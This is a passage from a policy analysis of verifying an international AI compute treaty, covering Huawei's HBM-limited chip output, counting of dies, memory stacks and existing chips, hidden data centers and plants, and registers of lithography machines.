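Huawei's experience is also the best argument for starting the count late. Patel and colleagues called HBM the bottleneck and argued that China would have no domestic accelerator industry without foreign supplies of it. They expected SMIC to make enough dies in 2025 for a million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, more than Huawei could match with memory. For 2026, they forecast that CXMT would make about 2 million HBM stacks, enough for 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs. They thought Huawei could have made more than 5 million if memory had been unlimited.

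On that forecast, the memory shortage would have left more than nine-tenths of the possible accelerators unbuilt, and a die without memory would have been worthless. The Chinese government seemed to agree that memory was short. Patel and colleagues report that in trade talks it asked Washington to loosen the controls on HBM but did not ask for access to TSMC or better lithography machines. If memory is so scarce, an inspector could reasonably track HBM stacks and ignore loose dies.

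The argument works less well for packaging. Packaging is scarce outside TSMC, but Huawei continued production despite losing perhaps a fifth to a quarter of its packages. A factory under government direction can absorb losses that would ruin a commercial supplier. Huawei's 910C is simpler than Nvidia's newest accelerators, though, so its results don't prove that a Chinese plant could package stolen Nvidia dies at a similar yield.

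The memory half of the argument has only partly held up. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million Ascends, about five times the number in the earlier forecast for China's own memory.

| Ascend model | Estimated units in 2026 | Source of memory |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | 750,000 | Lower-bandwidth memory, probably from CXMT |
| 910C | 430,000 | Stockpiled Samsung HBM, with the stock stretched by smuggling in 2025 |
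| 950DT | 240,000 | HBM from CXMT and XMC, a smaller Chinese maker |
| 950DT | 80,000 | Smuggled HBM |

These are model estimates made before the year had ended, and the first row relies on a press report of Huawei's plans. The total agrees with a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million units. In computing power, Epoch AI's estimate is 880,000 H100-equivalents, compared with about 240,000 for the earlier forecast of 300,000 910Cs.

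Epoch AI infers that half of the units, Huawei's 950PRs, have no HBM. It bases this on the chip's low bandwidth, its production date and a purported photograph in which the memory sits too far from the compute dies to be HBM. Huawei designed the 950PR for reading prompts, and on Epoch AI's figures it accounts for a little over 40 percent of Huawei's computing power in 2026. Patel and colleagues had dismissed the kind of memory it uses instead as unsuitable for leading models. The 950PR isn't a counterexample, because nobody has shown it training one.

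The 950PR and the 950DT use the same compute die, but only one gets HBM-class memory. That choice comes after the foundry has finished the die, so an inspector who saw only the bare die could not tell which product it would become. A stolen H100 die is less flexible, because its memory connections are built for HBM. But a government that planned to cheat could order a die that worked with either kind of memory, so a shortage of HBM would only partly limit that government.

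The argument also weakens over time, because dies can be stored until memory is available, as Huawei's were. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT's HBM production to grow from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 in 2026 and 100,000 in 2028. A die that is useless for lack of memory in one year may be usable two years later, and if it was left out of the ledger at first, there would be no record of it by then.

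Dies are also cheap to stockpile. By Patel's figures, Huawei paid about $170 per die, or less than $350 for the pair in a 910C. The chip's eight memory stacks cost more than $1,900 at the $15 per gigabyte that Epoch AI assumes for smuggled memory. A government that expected its own memory industry to improve would have good reason to buy as many dies as it could and wait.

The shortage does limit the total. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's output in 2026 will be less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in computing power, even with the stockpile and the smuggling. In Epoch's extreme case, Huawei smuggles ten times its domestic supply of HBM in 2028, at a cost of more than $40 billion, and still reaches only about 11 percent of Nvidia's output. Unfinished dies are therefore a minor problem for anyone concerned mainly with whether China could overtake the United States. They matter more under a treaty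 that sets a fixed limit on computing power, because 880,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for eight training clusters of 100,000 H100s.

### Which parts are usable for the next step

Paragraph 34(c) covers nuclear material that is suitable for the next step, whether or not the country holding it has a plant to do that step. Canada has no enrichment plant, but the uranium hexafluoride it produces is still under full safeguards. The IAEA counts hexafluoride even though enrichment is much rarer and harder than chip packaging, so a scarcity of packaging plants is a weak reason to leave dies and memory uncounted.

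By the same standard, a bare die is usable once the foundry has tested it. It still needs packaging, but Huawei's suppliers packaged foreign dies on a large scale when the authorities believed those dies had gone elsewhere. An untested wafer is only slightly further from use, since a packaging house can test it and cut it into dies. A partly fabricated wafer is much harder to use, because it would have to be finished by another advanced foundry with the same process, and a foundry would have great difficulty completing another company's wafers.

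HBM stacks can become accelerators elsewhere for the same reasons, at least in a country that can make or obtain logic dies. By 2025 China had more dies than memory, so it could build another 910C with every eight extra stacks but couldn't use extra dies until it got more memory. A country with no foundry would have little use for stacks unless it could steal dies as well. Unstacked memory dies are less usable, because stacking them is a difficult process that CXMT has taken years to learn.

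A finished accelerator is clearly usable for computing. A failed one is not, but if the allegation about recovered HBM is correct, it can still supply the scarcest part of a working accelerator. A ledger could therefore remove failed packages from the count only after they were destroyed, as the MIRI draft does for broken AI chips, and it would have to include packages whose processors were never powerful enough to count.

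## Existing chips, undeclared plants and chip-making machines

A ledger that starts at the foundry, memory plant or packaging line records only what those plants make after the ledger begins. It leaves out accelerators that companies already own and anything made at a plant where the treaty body has no inspectors. Koopmanschap and Barten treat these gaps as separate tasks. They say a treaty that limits computing power must keep declared data centers within the rules, bring every new chip into a declared data center, and find existing undeclared chips. For each task, they ask how low the limit can go before enforcement fails, and call that level the "enforcement breaking point".

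There is no obvious limit at which tracking new chips would fail, because inspectors follow every chip from the factory, however few a cheater would need. Searching for hidden chips gets harder as the limit falls, and Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to fail first. But if the tracking works, the search has to succeed only once, when the treaty begins, because the hidden stock can't grow afterwards.

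### Twenty million chips already sold

In July 2026 Koopmanschap and Barten used Epoch AI's data to estimate that there were 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of them to an owning company. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million to other owners, some of them small but known companies and some unidentified. Epoch AI had found the buildings that house about 3 million chips, or 15 percent of the total. Its catalog covers only sites large enough to check from permits, company documents and satellite images, so a government with legal powers should be able to find far more.

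The stock has grown since. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reported a total of 15 million in January. Epoch AI's *AI chips*, a running list of its findings, gives growth of 2.6 times in a year. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, this figure compares all the chips sold up to the second quarter of 2026 with all those sold up to a year earlier. At that rate, the total would have reached about 24 million H100-equivalents by mid-2026. In the third quarter, Broadcom alone shipped about 800,000 of the TPU accelerators it makes for Google, equal to 4 percent of the 20.2 million.

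Most of these chips would be easy to declare. Epoch AI's analysis of customs records suggests that 72 percent of the computing power sold since 2022 ended up in the United States. Its *AI Chip Owners* attributes most of the world's total to a few very large companies such as Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta, which could quickly report what they own. The ownership figures are less useful for the remainder because they put a significant minority of chips under "Other" and leave out unsold stock. They also show who owns the chips but not where they are, whereas a treaty would hold each government responsible for the chips on its territory.

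Smuggled chips would be harder to count, and Epoch AI leaves them out of its ownership figure for China. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that smugglers moved between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be about a third of all the computing power in the country. Nvidia sold these chips, so most are probably counted in the 20.2 million under the name of a buyer that no longer has them. Koopmanschap and Barten reason that governments could trace much of the unattributed 4.5 million, so the largest hidden cluster could have at most roughly on the order of a million chips. This limit holds only if companies still have the chips that Epoch AI attributes to them.

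Comparing two countries' trade statistics can expose such a gap. China reported $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia reported only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Epoch AI finds the pattern consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. At about $31,000 for an H100, the difference would buy at most about 100,000 of them, and fewer after paying for the rest of each server. A treaty body would learn from the comparison that chips were missing from Malaysia's declaration, but it would get no help finding them because the statistics don't include serial numbers or addresses.

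Nobody outside China could check its opening declaration closely. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* describes two separate estimates, one made by adding up supplies and the other by working back from what Chinese AI models need. Both came to about 2.8 million H100-equivalents, including chips that Chinese companies use remotely. ChinaTalk is confident of the figure only within an order of magnitude, so the two could agree by chance. Epoch AI's count of smuggled chips includes only those that physically entered China, and its middle estimate implies about 2 million H100-equivalents in the country by the end of 2025. If Beijing declared 1.5 million, none of these estimates could show that it was false.

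### The first 120 days

The MIRI draft would account for existing chips through a register that each country would have to submit within 120 days. The register serves the same purpose as the initial report in nuclear safeguards and has the same weakness, since any chip missing from it will be missing from every later update.

Scher and colleagues expect domestic authorities to do most of the searching, accompanied by foreign inspectors. A government can require owners to report, check distributors' sales records, interview the technicians who build data centers, and send in the police if it suspects concealment. Intelligence agencies probably already know where the largest sites are. Scher and colleagues think finding the big data centers would take days or weeks, but that moving smaller groups of chips into them could take longer because those sites might need new buildings.

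They also consider a staged version, in which countries would declare data centers with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those with more than 10,000 in the next 30. This would match the order in which foreign intelligence can check the declarations, but would give a government more time to hide its smaller clusters.

The search works well only for large sites, which Koopmanschap and Barten attribute to the cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat and needs large chillers or rows of cooling towers, which look out of place beside a building of perhaps 2,000 square meters. In the United States, only 3 percent of commercial buildings smaller than about 18,500 square meters have a cooling tower. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents uses the kind of chiller found on hospitals and hotels, and a site with 100 fits in a 12-meter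 shipping container with ordinary air-conditioning units.

In one test, software looked for data centers in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts and missed all four that were smaller. The sample was small, and intelligence agencies have better images, so 10,000 chips is only a reasonable guess at the smallest site an outside search could find. Electricity records could help find smaller sites, but getting them requires the cooperation of the local utility, which a cheating government would control. If a government was actively hiding its chips, Koopmanschap and Barten would not rule out secret sites of even 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

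Some owners would need a reason to declare their chips, because a register of serial numbers could lead investigators from a smuggled chip back to its seller. A treaty could offer an amnesty for chips declared within the 120 days, as governments sometimes do for illegal guns or unpaid taxes. American prosecutors might object, but an amnesty would probably make the opening count more accurate.

Article V also doesn't adequately cover unfinished parts. The draft defines AI chips as specialized integrated circuits, which might include a bare logic die but would not include a loose HBM stack. Article VI covers only new production, so a country could enter the treaty with an uncounted stockpile of HBM like the one Huawei held in 2024. Inspectors should list the dies and stacks held by chip designers, packaging plants and distributors when they list the finished chips.

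### How long the old chips would matter

If the world kept buying chips at the current pace, those made before the treaty would soon be a small part of the total. But a treaty might slow that pace. The MIRI draft lets the governing council cap production at a level that replaces aging chips and allows "modest expansion". The table compares the two cases, using 20 percent a year as an example of modest expansion and assuming that nobody retires old chips.

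| Years after the ledger opens | Old chips' share of all computing power, if the total grows 2.6 times a year | The same, if the total grows 20 percent a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 38% | 83% |
| 2 | 15% | 69% |
| 3 | 6% | 58% |
| 5 | 1% | 40% |

A share of the world total matters if the worry is that one country will outbuild the others. Under a treaty with a fixed limit on training, the amount of training a hidden cluster could do by itself matters, and that does not fall as other countries buy more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten list the amounts of training that four proposals would ban, measured in FLOP (arithmetic operations). The next table applies the MIRI draft's estimate that 16 H100s would need two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, and assumes that larger clusters lose no efficiency.

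| Hidden H100s | MIRI draft, 10^24 FLOP | Al Ramiah and colleagues, 10^25 FLOP | *A Narrow Path* and Aguirre, 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 12 days | 4 months | 32 years |
| 10,000 | 1 day | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100,000 | 3 hours | 1 day | 4 months |

Under the highest limit, a cluster small enough to avoid satellite detection would need more than three years for one banned training run, and its owner would have to keep it secret throughout. Under the MIRI limit, the same cluster could finish in about a day. An imperfect opening inventory is therefore acceptable under a high limit, but a treaty with a strict limit depends heavily on an accurate one.

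Hidden chips would also stay usable for a long time. Companies replace accelerators after a few years mainly because newer ones do more work for the same electricity, but that efficiency matters less to a government with a secret project. At the supercomputing center's fault rate of 0.45 percent a year, about 98 percent of a hidden cluster would still work after five years. Researchers also keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computation, so unless the treaty also stopped that research, the same chips could produce better models each year.

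### China's own supply chain

By late 2026 Chinese companies could carry out every stage of AI chip production, though none on the scale of the foreign leaders. SMIC makes the logic dies, companies such as JCET can package them, and CXMT was about to start limited production of HBM3E. Epoch AI estimates that China has received about 10 percent of the AI computing power sold worldwide since 2022, including chips it makes itself. A large data center in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, that Huawei equipped with its Ascend chips has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest data center.

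Epoch AI estimates that about two-thirds of the accelerators Huawei makes in 2026 use Chinese memory, and their logic dies presumably come from SMIC. A ledger kept only at plants in Taiwan and South Korea would record none of this production. If the ledger had existed since 2023, it would have recorded Huawei's stockpiled Samsung memory and any dies from TSMC, but none of the parts in the newer models.

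Such a ledger would also miss some production outside China. Micron makes its HBM outside South Korea, and TSMC now makes dies for Nvidia's Blackwell chips in Arizona.

The Chinese gap matters more if China has joined. Huawei's output is still tiny compared with Nvidia's, so an alliance that only wanted to know how many foreign chips reached China could ignore it for now. But Huawei's estimated 2026 output of 880,000 H100-equivalents would be enough for 55,000 clusters at the MIRI draft's limit. A treaty with China as a founding member could hardly list every Nvidia chip and none of Huawei's Ascends. CXMT's planned expansion would make the omission worse each year.

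Under the MIRI draft, SMIC would have to stop making AI chips until the technical body accepted the monitoring at its plants. Both the United States and China can veto the technical body's decisions, so the United States could keep SMIC's AI lines closed, and China could do the same to TSMC's in Arizona. Each would have a reason to let the other's inspectors in, though either could also use the veto to hold up a rival's industry.

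Koopmanschap and Barten assume that each government enforces the rules on its own territory. They leave open how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement, which is the main question at a plant like SMIC's. If inspectors relied on figures from the local authorities, the ledger would be only as reliable as the government it was meant to check.

### Could a government hide a plant?

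Koopmanschap and Barten think that a secret plant could not produce frontier AI chips today, because it would be too large and complex to build unnoticed. They expect this to remain true for some years. Barnett and colleagues also see no technical obstacle to spotting new plants, and Scher and colleagues describe building the capacity to make chips as a "lengthy and conspicuous process".

A government could make enough silicon for a hidden AI cluster on a small production line. A cluster of Ascend 910Cs equivalent to 10,000 H100s would take about 2,100 wafers, assuming 16 good dies per wafer and the loss of a quarter of the packages. A line making 200 wafers a month, or 1 percent of SMIC's reported 7-nanometer output in early 2025, would produce them in about ten months. The government would also need about 130,000 HBM stacks from another hidden plant or an old stockpile.

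A plant that makes 200 wafers a month needs nearly every type of machine that a plant making 20,000 does. It has to expose, etch, coat, clean and inspect each wafer over hundreds of steps, in very clean air and with a steady supply of special gases and chemicals. Most of the equipment comes from a few foreign companies. The smallest workable plant is therefore far bigger than its output would suggest, which is the best argument that nobody could hide one.

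No one has tested the claim the way researchers have tested the detection of data centers. Koopmanschap and Barten give it a few sentences and don't estimate the smallest plant that could make a usable accelerator. They accept that hidden plants become feasible as a treaty's limit falls, since fewer or simpler chips would then be enough, but argue that any such plant would still be larger than the data center it supplied, so the data center would escape detection before the plant did. The comparison of buildings is reasonable, but it leaves out the chips a cheater may already have, which require no plant and which a hidden plant could keep adding to.

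The argument would also weaken if making chips became simpler, or if countries learned to build the machines themselves. The MIRI draft would restrict research on better ways to make AI chips to prevent this. That might keep the leading methods from improving, but it would not stop a country from learning methods that others already use.

A government might not need a secret plant to make undeclared AI chips, because most of the world's advanced plants openly make chips for other purposes. One of these plants could make accelerator dies and report them as phone processors, or install undeclared machines. Baker lists these methods separately from secret plants because each needs a different check. Counters on the machines and records of material purchases can reveal false output figures. Inspectors can find extra machines by comparing the equipment on the floor with the declared list. To find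 a secret plant, governments have to rely on satellites, suppliers' sales records and inspections of suspicious sites.

### Recording the machines

All of these checks would work better if the treaty body had a list of chip-making machines. The list would show what plants could make and whether any machine is at an undeclared site, while a foundry ledger records what a known plant reports. The machines are also much harder to move in secret than chips. An extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine, which prints the finest layers on the most advanced chips, weighs about 180 tonnes. Only the Dutch company ASML makes them, and a few hundred exist.

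Each of the three groups has a version of this idea.

- Baker's illustration is the most complete. Countries would report the existence, location, specifications and unique identifier of every advanced chip-making machine, just as they would for AI chips. Inspectors would look for undeclared machines at the foundries and watch the destruction of old ones. Cameras might watch the main suppliers, and machines in transit would travel under surveillance.
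- Scher and colleagues would monitor "key inputs" to chip production and name EUV machines as a good place to start. Besides needing the governing council's consent, every sale of equipment for AI chips would be subject to tracking by the technical body.
- Koopmanschap and Barten would refuse sales outside the treaty by default. They suggest tracking the machines alongside the chips as a way to strengthen control over plants when the limit on chips gets lower, but they don't say how detailed the records should be.

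Nuclear inspectors have used both a light and a strict version of this method. Under the Additional Protocol, a country describes the places where it makes centrifuge parts and reports exports of listed equipment. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran went much further, as Baker describes. The IAEA could continuously monitor the workshops that made centrifuges and the stores that held spare ones, including by counting and numbering items. Iran also had to get approval for many nuclear-related imports.

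| | Light reporting of machines | Full accounting of machines |
|---|---|---|
| What the treaty body receives | Makers' sales and exports, and each plant's machine types and approximate capacity | The serial number, location and condition of each machine, updated whenever it moves |
| A machine sold abroad but missing from every declared plant | The totals don't match, but nobody knows which machine is missing | The missing machine and its last holder |
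| An undeclared machine in a declared plant | Nothing, unless inspectors have another reason to visit | Found when inspectors check the floor against the list |
| A declared plant that under-reports its output | A ceiling on what it could have made | The same ceiling, and actual use if the machines have counters |
| A machine made and used secretly in one country | Nothing | Nothing, until inspectors find it |

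Light reporting works best for machines that cross a border, because the seller's government and the buyer's government both report the sale. It is weaker where the maker and the plant are in the same country and could both leave the same machine out of their reports. China is the main concern because it is trying to build its own equipment industry, so a treaty would need inspectors at Chinese machine makers as well as at ASML.

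If a lithography machine can expose 2,000 wafers a day and each accelerator wafer goes through it 15 times, it could print about 4,000 wafers a month. That is enough for roughly 110,000 good dies the size of the H100's, provided the rest of the plant keeps up. Leaving one machine out of the records could therefore hide more dies than an error of several thousand in a count of the dies themselves.

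But the list would not catch a small amount of cheating at a declared plant. The 200 wafers a month in the example above would take such a machine about a day and a half. Every machine would be in its listed location and the plant's total output would be well below the ceiling, so inspectors would still have to count the wafers.

A list of EUV machines alone would also miss SMIC, which has never been able to buy one and makes its 7-nanometer chips by exposing each layer several times with older immersion lithography machines. Well over a thousand immersion machines exist worldwide, and many make ordinary chips. Full accounting seems sensible for every EUV machine and for the immersion machines at plants capable of 7-nanometer work, with only light reporting for other immersion machines and for etching, deposition and packaging equipment. Barnett and colleagues give control of equipment and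 materials a middle readiness rating, so even full accounting for this smaller group would need preparation.

The MIRI draft would have to change to support such a list. It defines controlled equipment as machines used to make AI chips and does not restrict sales of other advanced equipment between members. But a lithography machine prints whatever pattern is on its mask. A member could buy one to make phone chips without anyone's consent, then use it to make accelerators, and the treaty body might have no record of the purchase. The rule should depend on what a machine can make, as the nuclear starting point depends on what the material is suitable for.

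The records would also have to continue without a break. Iran removed the IAEA's cameras from its centrifuge workshops in 2022, and the agency has since said it can no longer establish how many centrifuges the country has made. Chip-making machines stay in use for decades, so a few years without records could leave lasting doubt about how many a country has. To address this risk, the MIRI draft requires a country leaving the treaty to hand over its advanced chip-making machines or make them permanently unusable during its 12 months' notice.
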